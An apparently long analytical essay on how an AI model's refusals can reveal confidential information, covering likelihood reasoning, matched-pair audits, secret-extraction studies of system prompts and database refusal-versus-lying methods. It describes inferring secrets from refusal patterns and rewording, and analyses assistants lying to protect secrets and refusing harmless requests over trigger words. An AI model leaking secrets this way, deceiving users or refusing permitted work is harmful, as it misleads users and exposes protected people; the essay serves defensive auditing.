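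In September 1979, the department classified a letter containing Hansen's own design. A Wisconsin newspaper published the letter, and the government dropped its case against the magazine. Hansen's design was not as good as Morland's, so classification did not prove that a design would work. The Progressive (1979) printed Morland's article in November and his corrections in December, some of which came from information he had gathered during the court case.

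The government's initial objection left open which parts of the article were right, but the explanations in the affidavits and the ruling confirmed the article's central ideas. A developer that writes detailed reasons into its assistant's refusals could make the same mistake. However, the department's confirmation was authoritative because it knew how the weapons worked. An assistant may refuse a procedure because of its topic or vocabulary, without any information about whether the procedure works.

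DeVolpi and colleagues thought the government had exaggerated the danger. They estimated that a country starting from Morland's article would still need a multibillion-dollar programme, and argued that the material was almost useless to another country without official verification. If they were right, the government's confirmation supplied much of what the article lacked.

### Why the signal may be weak

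No published experiment seems to have measured whether an assistant's refusals guide people towards dangerous procedures. Anyone setting a refusal rule therefore has to judge how well the example's assumptions fit the real system. There are several reasons to think those assumptions overstate the risk.

Much of the information is already public. Governments publish lists of controlled pathogens and chemicals, and AI developers publish the categories of request their models should refuse. If an asker already believes from such a list that a procedure is 90% likely to be dangerous, a refusal from the assistant that mistakenly refuses 5% of harmless requests raises that only to 99%. But refusals add this little only for items that the lists identify. A list might name a material without identifying which of the hundreds of procedures involving it are dangerous, and refusals could then reveal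 this. This is an attention hazard by Bostrom's definition, because singling out one item from a long public list still shortens the search.

Refusals also depend on wording. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took 130 prompts that eight small open models had all answered and added one harm-related word, unrelated to the prompt, to the end of each. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

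One model's refusal rate rose by 33 percentage points even on prompts where it could reliably identify the stray word in a separate chat. It almost never refused a set of harmless prompts until the researchers added words their method had ranked most likely to trigger refusal. With those words, its refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. The largest of the eight models had 27 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in the largest commercial systems.

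A refused procedure may therefore just have an alarming name. Such mistakes make refusals less informative, but they offer less protection than the table suggests because an asker can rule out many of them by rewording the request, as with the personnel assistant. If the mistakes under two descriptions were independent, the assistant would refuse both descriptions of about nine dangerous procedures and 2.5 harmless ones. A procedure refused both times would then have a 78% chance of being dangerous, compared with 16% after a single refusal. In practice the mistakes would overlap, so the figure would probably be lower than 78%.

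For the same reason, a developer shouldn't add random refusals to hide the accurate ones. Raising the mistaken refusal rate from 0.5% to 5% would mean refusing about 45 more harmless procedures, and a user could undo some of the effect by asking again.

Refusals also depend on which company built the assistant. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* reports that Claude 4 Opus frequently refused biology questions, while OpenAI's models gave more flat refusals to questions about chemical risks. Some refusals in the study were clear false positives. Refusals vary too much between companies for the danger of a request to be their only cause.

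Even a fairly reliable signal may be hard to use. If 66% of refused procedures are dangerous, about one in three is harmless, and the asker may need equipment and training to find out which. People with those resources are also the most likely to know the dangerous procedures already. Refusals would be most useful to someone who could test a procedure but couldn't have chosen it unaided, and it is unclear how many such people there are. They also couldn't treat a refusal as proof that a procedure works, since the assistant may be just as likely to refuse one that would fail.

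Researchers could measure part of this risk without using real hazards. They could choose an arbitrary, harmless property that some procedures have, make an assistant refuse to give those procedures, and compare how quickly people find them with and without access to the refusals. This would show how much searching the refusals save, though not whether people with harmful intentions would use them this way.

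### Broad categories and narrow ones

The Department of Energy now trains its staff not to reveal secrets through the way they decline to comment. *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would help an outsider locate classified information or confirm that it is classified or accurate. The department warns that using "No Comment" selectively may confirm a secret. It advises staff to consider a reply such as "We do not comment on this type of information" for any question about a classified subject area. The department's briefing on the policy (2014) adds that a comment can cause harm just by drawing attention to the information.

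The bulletin's rules for collecting public documents follow the same logic. Employees may collect articles on a subject such as nuclear weapons, but they must not limit the collection to articles that contain classified information. Anyone who saw such a collection would know which articles to read. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still includes a "no comment" policy.

The bulletin also lets employees comment in presentations and discussions when they know the specific information is unclassified. This helps the public, but it creates the selective pattern the department warns about. If an official answers nine questions about a subject and declines the tenth, the audience may guess that the tenth answer is secret.

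Developers face the same choice between broad and narrow refusals. Suppose published categories divide the 1,000 procedures into 20 groups of 50, and all ten dangerous procedures are in one group. An assistant that refuses the whole group refuses 40 harmless procedures along with the ten dangerous ones, so 20% of the refused procedures are dangerous. Someone who has read the policy learns nothing more by asking about each procedure in the group or rewording the questions.

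If the assistant instead answers most of the harmless questions in that group, its refusals reveal much more. If it mistakenly refuses 0.5% of the harmless questions, it refuses 9.5 dangerous procedures and 0.2 harmless ones on average, so a refused procedure has about a 98% probability of being dangerous. If it mistakenly refuses 5%, the probability is still 83%. The published category has already narrowed the search from 1,000 procedures to 50, and the individual refusals narrow it to about ten.

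The broad rule refuses slightly fewer harmless procedures than the original assistant, which mistakenly refused 5% of them across the whole field (40 instead of 49.5), and an asker can't get around it by rephrasing. However, the entire burden falls on people who work in that one category. If the ten dangerous procedures were in ten different categories, the same approach would refuse 500 procedures, half of the field.

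Changes to a broad rule can also reveal information. If an assistant answered questions about a procedure last month and refuses them now, the asker may infer that the developer has learned of a new danger. For a similar reason, the Department of Energy generally forbids staff to disclose even that a document is under review for classification. A developer can reduce the risk by adding whole categories of procedures to the rule instead of single procedures.

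If an assistant refuses every request in a category but gives a specific reason only for the dangerous procedures, the asker can identify those procedures from the reasons. Li and colleagues found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 refusals without a stated reason were identical, while newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons.

The choice between the two approaches depends on whether a competent reader of public sources could already pick out the dangerous procedures in a category. If so, narrow refusals reveal little and let the assistant answer more questions. If not, the developer should treat the list of dangerous procedures as a secret and have the assistant refuse the whole category.

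## Test the refusals with matched true and false questions

A developer or auditor who already knows the secret can measure how much the refusals reveal. They ask the assistant about true and false claims, then compare how often it refuses each kind.

Suppose a retailer plans to close 200 of its 1,000 shops. Its internal assistant has the list and an instruction to keep it confidential. An auditor asks the assistant about all 200 shops on the list and 200 similar shops that will stay open.

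### Writing the pairs

An auditor can write the false half of a matched pair by altering the true claim. Automated fact-checking benchmarks get their false claims this way, according to *Fact-check?* (2026). For example, the auditor might ask "Is the Leeds shop going to close?" and then ask the same about Bradford, provided the two shops are similar in size and sales.

The false claim should also be about as plausible as the true one. If the shops on the list are mostly small and unprofitable, an assistant without the list might still refuse more questions about them, because the future of a struggling shop is a sensitive subject. The test would then indicate a leak, even though someone who already knew which shops were struggling would learn nothing from those refusals.

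Differences in wording can also produce a false alarm. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), a classifier given only the questions predicted with 76% accuracy whether ChatGPT would refuse them. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a set of geography questions, includes some with false premises. Qwen3.5-27B declined 13.6% of the answerable questions that used the same templates as the false-premise ones, compared with 1.9% across the whole set. The researchers therefore compared refusals only within those templates.

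When the secret is in the assistant's instructions or documents, the auditor can avoid both problems by running a second copy with a different list, on which Bradford closes and Leeds stays open. Each claim is then true for one copy and false for the other, so wording and plausibility can't explain a gap in refusals. If the model learned the secret in training, the auditor can test a model that never learned it on the same pairs. Any gap in that model's refusals comes from the questions or from chance.

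The auditor should word each question several ways, since *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) lists paraphrasing among the sources of mistaken refusals. Both questions in a pair should be in the same language, because refusal rates can differ between languages. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined none of the medical questions in English, but 1.5% of those in Swahili and 2% of those in Zulu.

Negated questions need a separate comparison. Suppose the assistant refuses 90% of questions that name a shop on the list and 10% of questions that name any other shop:

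| Question | Claim in the question | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Will the Leeds shop close? | True | 90% |
| Will the Bradford shop close? | False | 10% |
| Will the Leeds shop stay open? | False | 90% |
| Will the Bradford shop stay open? | True | 10% |

Across all four rows, the assistant refuses 50% of true claims and 50% of false ones, so an auditor who combines the rows will miss the leak. But the refusals still identify Leeds. The refusal rates differ by 80 points between the first two rows, and by 80 points in the opposite direction between the last two.

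### Asking the questions and labelling the replies

The auditor should ask each question several times, each time in a new conversation, because the same model may refuse once and answer the next time. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models often, but not consistently, cited an event's year as their reason for refusing a question about it. Because repeated replies about one shop are evidence about only that shop, the auditor should first calculate a refusal rate for each question and then compare the average rates for true and false claims.

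A label of "refused" or "answered" is too coarse, because the different kinds of answer matter:

| Label | Possible reply to "Is the Leeds shop going to close?" |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss shop closures." |
| Denial | "No, it's staying open." |
| Confirmation | "Yes, in March." |
| Partial answer | "I can't discuss individual shops, but some in the north will close." |
| Doesn't know | "I have no information about that." |

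*Refusal Steering* (2025) labels a model's denial of well-documented events as a refusal, which makes sense in a study of politically sensitive topics. In a matched-pair test, counting denials as refusals could hide a complete leak. The assistant with the door code denies every wrong digit and refuses to discuss the right one, so its refusal rate would be 100% for both true and false claims.

The last label is from *MemArena* (2026), which separates "don't know" from "refuse". An assistant that has the list and claims not to know is also withholding the content, so the auditor should compare the rates with and without the "don't know" replies.

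A reply can also reveal the secret while refusing the request. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), 27 of the 52 replies that leaked a protected value quoted it while declining. The auditor should therefore record whether a reply contains the secret separately from whether it refuses.

Software that looks for stock phrases can mislabel answers as refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a manual check confirmed that 63 of the 67 replies flagged by such a filter were refusals. The other four were substantive answers that contained one of the phrases. All four were about North Korea, and they included the only flagged reply from Gemma 3 and the only one from Mistral, so the filter alone would have wrongly recorded a refusal for each model.

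Negative answers are especially easy to mistake for refusals. Au and colleagues found that a reply such as "there is no information about her pseudonyms" matched one of their refusal patterns, so they added rules to exclude it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tells its labellers that saying something doesn't exist is not in itself a refusal.

These errors affect the results for false claims more, because the assistant denies false claims more often. Suppose it refuses 75% of true claims and 45% of false ones, and denies the remaining 55% of false claims. If the software mistakes a fifth of those denials for refusals, the measured refusal rate for false claims rises to 56%, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 19. A person should check a sample of responses from each group without knowing which claims are true.

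Refusals of true and false claims can differ in form even when their rates are equal. Suppose the assistant refuses 60% of true claims and 60% of false ones, but uses one stock sentence for 45% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones. That sentence has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the claim being true. The auditor should compare the length and wording of refusals for true and false claims, including how often the same text recurs. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) used recurrence to separate standard refusals from those a model had written individually.

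The time before a refusal can also differ, because an output filter needs some generated text before it can act and an input filter doesn't. No one seems to have published measurements of whether assistants take longer to refuse true claims than false ones.

### Checking what the assistant knows

If the assistant doesn't know the secret, equal refusal rates show only that it had nothing to leak. A later version with access to the secret could still leak it. The auditor can check whether the assistant knows the secret by removing the confidentiality instruction from a copy and seeing whether the copy answers the same questions correctly.

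In tests of assistants that remember their users, it is easy to mistake ignorance for discretion. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), commercial assistants withheld personal information about 69% of the time in two settings where they retained memories, and 86% of the time in a third where they did not. *FORGETMENOT* warns against reading the increase as a rise in refusals. *MemArena* likewise attributes much of the apparent privacy of the systems it tested to forgetting or noise.

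A model may also judge true claims more accurately than false ones, as the GPT and GLM models in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) generally did. If a model refuses when it is unsure, it could refuse more false claims than true ones for reasons unrelated to confidentiality. Someone could still learn from that difference, but changing the confidentiality instruction probably wouldn't remove it.

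Before relying on a clean result, the auditor should confirm that the test can detect a leak. The simplest way is to instruct one copy of the assistant to deny false claims and refuse true ones, which should produce a gap of nearly 100 points. Researchers have also released models with known secrets for auditors to practise on. Those in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) play a word-guessing game and were trained to deny wrong guesses. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added models with other secrets, such as the user's gender.

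### Calculating the leak

Suppose the retailer's assistant refuses questions about 150 of the 200 shops that will close and 90 of the 200 that will stay open. The refusal rates are 75% and 45%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. With a different sample of questions, the gap would be slightly different. The auditor can estimate that uncertainty with the standard formula for a 95% interval:

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

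Here p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates for true and false claims, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. The result is 30 points plus or minus about 9, or roughly 21 to 39. Since zero is well outside this range, chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

The formula treats the two groups as separate samples. An auditor can often get a narrower interval by analyzing the questions as pairs, because the assistant is likely to refuse some questions whether the claim is true or false. If the assistant refused only the true claim in 75 pairs and only the false claim in 15, the interval would be about 22 to 38 points.

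The likelihood ratio is 75% ÷ 45%, or about 1.67. One shop in five will close, so the prior is 0.20. If asked about all 1,000 shops, the assistant would refuse for 150 of the 200 that will close and about 360 of the 800 that will stay open. A refusal therefore raises the probability of closure to 150 ÷ 510, or 0.29. An answer would lower it to about 0.10, before anyone considers what the answer said.

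### Asking several questions about the same fact

An asker can learn a lot from several refusals, even if each one reveals little. An employee could ask whether the Leeds shop will renew its lease, recruit for next year or order new fittings. If the assistant decides independently for each question whether to refuse, every refusal multiplies the odds by 1.67. Five refusals turn odds of 1 to 4 into about 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.76.

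The assistant won't usually refuse all five, and any answers count against a closure:

| Refusals out of five | How often, if the shop will close | How often, if it will stay open | Probability of closure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 2% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 40% | 11% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 26% | 28% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 9% | 34% | 0.06 |
| 0 or 1 | 2% | 26% | 0.02 or less |

Uncertainty about the ratio also compounds with each question. Its 95% interval is about 1.4 to 2.0, so the probability after five refusals could be from about 0.58 to 0.88.

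Repeating a question to a filter with fixed rules gives the asker no new information, because a filter that refuses the question once will refuse it every time, whether or not the shop is going to close. Each later refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 0.29 after a hundred attempts. If the assistant's replies vary, repetition shows how often it refuses that question, but not whether the list or the wording causes the refusals.

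Different questions about one fact usually fall between these extremes. The auditor can measure how much a second question adds by testing only claims that the assistant refused the first time. If the assistant then refuses 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, the second refusal has a ratio of only about 1.13 and raises the probability from 0.29 to 0.32.

### Published comparisons

No published study seems to have compared an assistant's refusal rates on matched true and false claims. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) made the closest comparison in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They gave three models a secret code and instructed them to protect it and neither confirm nor deny guesses. They then sent 20 requests containing a true fragment of the code, 20 containing a nearly identical but incorrect fragment, and 20 containing neither.

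| Model | Neither | Incorrect fragment | True fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0% | 15% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's refusals clearly depended on whether the fragment was correct. MiMo refused 8 times when the fragment was correct and 3 times when it was incorrect, a gap that could be due to chance, but some of its refusals gave away more by mentioning the secret as the reason for refusing. Gemini showed no gap, but with no refusals in 20 requests, its refusal rate could still be as high as about 14%. The experiment used a single fragment of one code, so it shows that such leaks occur in current models but not how common they are. The study's main measure, whether a model stated the full code, would have missed this kind of leak.

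Other studies are further from a matched comparison. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to fact-check 61,514 claims. The models gave no verdict on 10% to 43% of them, but these rates combine true and false claims. In *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025), three older models refused questions about North Korea most often when the topic was gossip and least often when it was verified. Because the topics differed, their sensitivity may explain the gap in refusals. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) reports unanswered true claims and misinformation separately, but takes them from different datasets.

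The evidence is better that refusals influence what an observer concludes. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated users who talked to an assistant over many sessions. The users declined to discuss a personal attribute 7 to 19 percentage points more often when its value was sensitive. For example, users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 points more often than those with it. After a refusal, the assistant's next guess shifted 11 to 33 points towards the sensitive value, depending on the attribute. These results are associations, and the refusals came from the simulated users, not the assistant, but the inference from a refusal to a sensitive value is the same.

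### What a clean result can't prove

If an auditor asks 200 questions of each kind and the assistant refuses about half of both sets, with no measured gap between them, the 95% interval extends almost ten points in either direction. The auditor would miss a real gap of that size in about half of such tests. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions, so narrowing the interval to five points in either direction would take 800 questions of each kind, and narrowing it to two points would take about 5,000.

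If an assistant refuses 55% of true claims and 45% of false ones, the gap is ten points and the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, but five independent refusals would still raise a probability of 0.20 to about 0.41. When refusals are rare, even a small gap can matter. An assistant that refuses 4% of true claims and 1% of false ones has a gap of only three points but a ratio of 4, so a report should give both figures. With 200 questions of each kind, the auditor would expect eight refusals of true claims and two of false ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

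*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) distinguishes three tasks that are easy to confuse in safety testing. Finding a leak takes one prompt that produces it. Estimating how common leaks are takes a random sample. Certifying that there are none requires a guarantee covering every prompt the system might receive. The paper counts a leak only when the secret appears in the output, so its figures don't measure gaps in refusal rates, but testing for those gaps involves the same three tasks.

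To show what limited testing misses, they trained two open models on invented secrets and then trained them to refuse requests for those secrets. They wrote and ran 4,096 prompts for each secret. Of 48 combinations of secret and model version, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. An auditor who tried only 256 randomly chosen prompts would have found no leak in about 41% of those 30, mostly because the leaks were rare. Thirteen of the 30 leaked on seven prompts or fewer. If only one prompt leaks, an auditor has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

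A sample of 256 prompts without a leak does support a weaker conclusion. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts (about 1.1%) leak. That may not be very reassuring if a single reply can reveal the secret.

Focusing on the kinds of prompt that had already produced leaks found more leaking prompts, but it did not reduce the number of leaking systems the test missed. The method can't narrow the search until it finds a first leak.

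Even a complete check applies only to the prompts and conditions it covered. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 48 combinations changed from safe to leaking. A separate automated search using other prompts also recovered that secret. The auditor should therefore test the system as customers will use it and repeat the test when the developer changes how it runs.

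Feng and Stiller also prove that certification is difficult in general. Once someone finds a leaking prompt, anyone can check it quickly. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete, so unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong, there isn't always a short proof that an auditor could check quickly. Certification is even harder when replies involve chance and the developer must show that every prompt's probability of leaking stays within a set limit.

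These results concern worst cases, and some designs are easier to certify. An auditor could efficiently certify a simplified model that processes short stretches of text separately and combines them only once at the end. Certification becomes hard again if the model has two layers that each draw on the whole input.

Feng and Stiller note that a trusted output filter can also guarantee that the secret's text never appears, by replacing every reply that contains it with a safe one. But the filter's refusals could still reveal the secret, as with the door code.

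## Decide by the question and not by the answer

A system can stop its refusals from revealing an answer by making them answer-independent, which means it decides whether to refuse using only the question and its own earlier replies.

The rule comes from the research on statistical databases that produced the term "simulatable". Before releasing a figure like the highest salary in a department, such a database has to check whether the new answer, combined with earlier ones, would expose someone's record. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* contrasts this with offline auditing, which examines a finished set of replies and so detects a breach only after it has happened.

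### Three private numbers

Suppose a database holds three people's private numbers, 3, 4 and 9, in that order. It may answer questions about groups, but nobody should be able to work out any one person's number. A user has already learned from it that the largest of the three is 9, and now asks for the larger of the first two.

The true answer is 4, which would show that the 9 belongs to the third person, so a database that checks the true answer will refuse. If one of the first two numbers had been 9, the database would have replied, because an answer of 9 doesn't show which of the two people has it. The asker can work this out too, and can infer from the refusal that the third number is 9.

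A safer database checks every set of numbers that fits its earlier replies and refuses if answering would expose someone in any of those sets. Answering would expose someone if the numbers were 3, 4 and 9, which fit the earlier replies, so the database refuses whether or not those are the real numbers.

| Numbers held | Larger of the first two | Would the answer expose the third number? | Database that checks the true answer | Database that checks all possible numbers |
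|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 9 | 4 | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| 9, 4, 3 | 9 | No | Answers "9" | Refuses |
| 4, 9, 3 | 9 | No | Answers "9" | Refuses |

Suppose a user knows that three salaries add up to £90,000 and asks a database for the largest. The largest must be at least £30,000, and only an answer of exactly £30,000 would reveal all three salaries, because they would then have to be equal. If the database refuses only in that case, the user can infer from the refusal that each salary is £30,000.

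*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2014), the journal version of the work, calls the safer database simulatable because the asker could simulate its decision procedure without access to the data. Any two sets of numbers that fit the earlier replies lead to the same decision, so a refusal gives the asker no reason to favour one over the other.

Being simulatable makes only the refusals safe. A database that answers every question is simulatable, since anyone can predict that it will never refuse, but its answers can still expose people. To keep the answers safe, the database also refuses whenever answering would expose someone under any possible set of numbers. The real numbers are always one of those sets, so an answer that passes this check can't expose anyone.

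The order of the questions matters. If the asker had first requested the larger of the first two numbers, the database could have answered "4", which doesn't show whose number it is. It would then have had to refuse to give the largest of all three, because any answer above 4 would be the third person's number. The database therefore needs to keep a record of its replies, with a single record for any two askers who might share them.

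### Databases that protect particular facts

The numbers example protects everyone's data equally. Researchers in controlled query evaluation instead study databases that must protect particular facts while answering as many other questions as possible. George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet studied refusal as a way to do this in *Answering queries without revealing secrets* (1983). Other researchers later proposed false answers instead of refusals, and Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti compared the two methods and combined them.

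*Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) uses the example of a patient called Lisa, whose health record lists a broken arm, a broken leg, a low workload and high costs. The secret is the combination of low workload and high costs. The asker knows that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs.

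The database can tell the asker that Lisa's arm is broken, since this reveals only half of the secret. If the asker then asks whether her leg is broken, "yes" would reveal the other half, while "no" would be harmless. But if the database refused only when the true answer was "yes", its refusal would confirm that her leg is broken and so reveal the whole secret. Biskup's refusal method therefore tests both possible answers and refuses if either would reveal a secret, so it would refuse the question about Lisa's leg even if her leg were fine.

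To do this, the database needs the list of secrets, a description of what the asker knew at the start, and a log of its replies. It adds each possible answer to the log in turn and checks whether a secret would follow. But if the asker can already deduce the correct answer from the log, the database gives it, because a refusal would protect nothing.

As Biskup states it, the guarantee requires that, whatever the asker asks, each secret on the list is false in some possible database that fits what the asker knew at the start and would have given the same replies. The asker can therefore never be certain that any of the secrets is true.

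Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* sets out several assumptions on which the guarantee depends. The asker's initial knowledge must not imply a secret, and the database must be able to determine whether one statement follows from others. The paper also assumes that the asker knows which facts are protected and how the database decides when to refuse.

That last assumption makes the database refuse more often. If the asker didn't know that the combination of Lisa's workload and costs was protected, they couldn't tell why the database had refused a question about her leg. The database might then be able to answer "no" truthfully and refuse only when the answer was "yes". Biskup and Weibert report that earlier research reached the general conclusion that databases must be more restrictive when the asker knows what they protect.

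Users can often find out what an assistant protects, as the automated search of Tulu-3 showed. A user who learns this later can also reinterpret old refusals.

### Refusing compared with lying

A database that lies doesn't reveal that it is withholding anything, so it only has to test the true answer. But its lies must be consistent with each other, so it has to protect more than the individual secrets.

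Suppose a database of job applicants must hide whether someone has cancer and whether they have AIDS, and one applicant has cancer. If the database truthfully confirms that the applicant has one of the two illnesses, it can't later deny both without contradicting itself. A database that protects secrets by lying must therefore deny from the start that the applicant has either illness, while one that protects them by refusing to answer can confirm that the applicant has one of them and then refuse to reveal which.

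| Method | Answers tested | Response when there is a risk | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Both "yes" and "no" | Refuses if either answer would reveal a secret | Withholds some harmless answers |
| Lying | The true answer | Gives the opposite answer if the true one would show that at least one secret is true | Gives false information, and must hide even that one of several secrets is true |
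| Combining | The true answer, then the opposite if the true one is unsafe | Lies if the opposite answer is safe, otherwise refuses | Gives false information |

An assistant using the combined method would claim that Lisa's leg isn't broken, because that lie reveals nothing. In the applicant's case, it could confirm that they have one of the illnesses but would then have to refuse to say which. It can give more correct answers than it could with either method alone, because it doesn't have to hide every "one of these is true" statement or refuse whenever an untrue answer would be harmful.

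Which method works better depends partly on what counts as a secret. Researchers distinguish potential secrets, which need protection only if they are true, from secrecies, where the asker must not learn whether the claim is true or false. "This person has cancer" might be a potential secret, because the database is allowed to reveal that someone is healthy. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) put both kinds into one framework. *Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) then compared all 12 combinations of the two kinds of secret, the three methods, and whether the asker knows the list of secrets.

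*For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) found that when the asker doesn't know which information is secret, refusing can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers. Biskup and Weibert add that every answer a refusing database gives is reliable, which matters to a nurse choosing a patient's medication. Whether an assistant may ever lie is a separate question from whether lying or refusing hides more.

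### When "I don't know" is also a leak

These comparisons assume that the database can answer every question. Many databases have gaps, and Biskup and Weibert show that revealing a gap can be unsafe. If the database refuses when an applicant has cancer but returns "I don't know" when it has no record, the refusal confirms the cancer. Their method for incomplete databases therefore refuses in both cases. It still returns "no" when the database shows that the applicant is healthy and that answer reveals nothing else.

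Even when both "yes" and "no" would reveal a secret, refusing only when the answer is "yes" or "no" shows that the database has one of them. An asker might then use earlier replies to work out which. So here too, the method refuses when the database has no answer. Biskup and Weibert prove that, under their assumptions, no safe method can make fewer of these extra refusals.

However, their guarantee is weaker than that of consistent refusal. A refusal about cancer now means "yes" or "I don't know", so the asker can't be certain of the answer, but the refusal can still be strong evidence of cancer. For example, a database of 1,000 applicants might record cancer for 20, no cancer for 930 and nothing for the other 50. Someone who asks about all of them gets 70 refusals, 20 of them for applicants whose records show cancer. A refusal therefore raises the probability of a cancer record from 2% to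 29%.

*Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Tadros, 2010) treats "how well" a system must hide something as a separate choice from what it hides, from whom and when. The usual guarantee in this field requires only that the asker still considers an alternative possible. An assistant's refusal rule should normally meet a stricter standard, because a 29% chance of cancer could be enough for an employer to reject an applicant.

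Questions joined by "or" can also defeat a method that works for simpler questions. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that forbids revealing a person's name and date of birth together. A database that holds both could safely release either one. Under one of the paper's methods, the database gives an answer only if that answer would follow no matter which of the two facts it released.

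The database then won't confirm that a customer's name is Ann or that she was born on a particular date. But if someone asks whether her name is Ann or she was born on that date, the answer is "yes" whichever fact the database chooses to release. If the record contained only one of those facts, the database would have confirmed it, so the asker can conclude that both are true. Cima and colleagues prove that this method preserves confidentiality for simpler questions but not for those joined by "or". A more cautious method, which uses only the facts that the database would release under every choice, is safe for both.

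Their paper also shows how to avoid protecting too much. An older style of rule for concealing who is in hospital would make the database hide that the hospital has any patients, though nobody would believe it had none. Their rule hides which people are patients and can make an exception for those who consent to disclosure.

### When an assistant can refuse consistently

The retailer plans to close 200 of its 1,000 shops. If the asker knows only those totals, any shop could be on the list, so a "yes" or "no" about any of them would reveal part of the secret. Under the database rule, the assistant should refuse every question about whether a particular shop will close. A refusal then leaves each shop's probability of closing at 0.20.

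A refusal rule has to be safe to publish, as well as independent of the answer. The retailer can refuse consistently because its rule, "We don't discuss the future of individual shops", doesn't name any shop and so could be published. If the developer instead had a filter refuse any question that named one of the 200 closing shops, it would still decide from the question alone. But the asker couldn't predict its refusals without the list, so each one would reveal a closure. A filter that has learned which procedures are dangerous has the same problem.

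The rule must also treat true and false claims alike. If it blocks questions containing the word "close" but allows "Will the Leeds shop be open next Christmas?", the model may answer "yes" for shops that are staying open and decline for the rest. The retailer should define the rule by subject, so that it covers any question about whether a shop will close or stay open.

A refusal protects information only if the asker can't work it out from earlier answers. Suppose the retailer announces that it will close either its Hull or its Goole warehouse, and the assistant has already told someone that Hull will stay open. That person can infer that Goole will close, even if the assistant refuses to discuss it. Totals can also reveal withheld information. If the assistant has already said that all but three shops in a county will stay open, and then says that three will close, the asker knows which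 ones.

The rule also has to apply however and wherever someone asks. As in the example of Lisa's leg, a question can expose a secret without mentioning it. A question about renewing the Leeds lease may reveal as much as one about closing the shop. The retailer can extend the rule to leases, recruitment and new fittings, or it can answer those questions with a system that has no access to the closure plans.

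An assistant should follow the same rule in every language. The models Pan and Xu tested all refused more questions in Chinese than in English, so someone could compare the two and learn what the Chinese refusals withheld. The rule should also be the same across products, because users can compare their answers too, as they did with ChatGPT's blocked names. If an older version of the retailer's assistant is still available and answers questions about closures, a stricter new version protects little.

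A consistent rule can make an exception for facts that have become public. Once the retailer announces that the Leeds shop will close, the assistant can confirm it, as Biskup's method gives answers the asker can already deduce. The developer should base this exception on the public announcement, not the internal list, so that anyone can see why the assistant's reply changed.

### Where consistent refusal fails

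Sometimes describing what an assistant refuses to discuss reveals the secret. A company secretly negotiating to buy a rival called Northgate can't publish the rule "We don't discuss Northgate", but it can publish "We don't discuss acquisitions", which covers Northgate and every other company. A broader rule may not work for someone who has asked a chatbot's developer to delete their personal data. To conceal them, the rule might have to cover questions about anyone, and few people would use a chatbot that followed it.

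A broader class also gives little protection if it has only one plausible member. If analysts already think there is a 95% chance that Northgate is the target, a consistent refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves that probability at 95%. Biskup and Weibert's guarantee likewise doesn't apply when the asker's initial knowledge already implies the secret.

The timing of a refusal rule can reveal a secret even when the rule treats every question alike. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the retailer decided on closures this week, and that it would introduce its refusal rule in 80% of weeks with such a decision and, for unrelated reasons, in 2% of other weeks. If the assistant starts refusing this week, the probability of a decision rises to 82%. The retailer can avoid this by introducing the rule before it has anything to hide and keeping it afterwards. Many listed companies similarly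 stop commenting for a fixed period before every set of results, good or bad.

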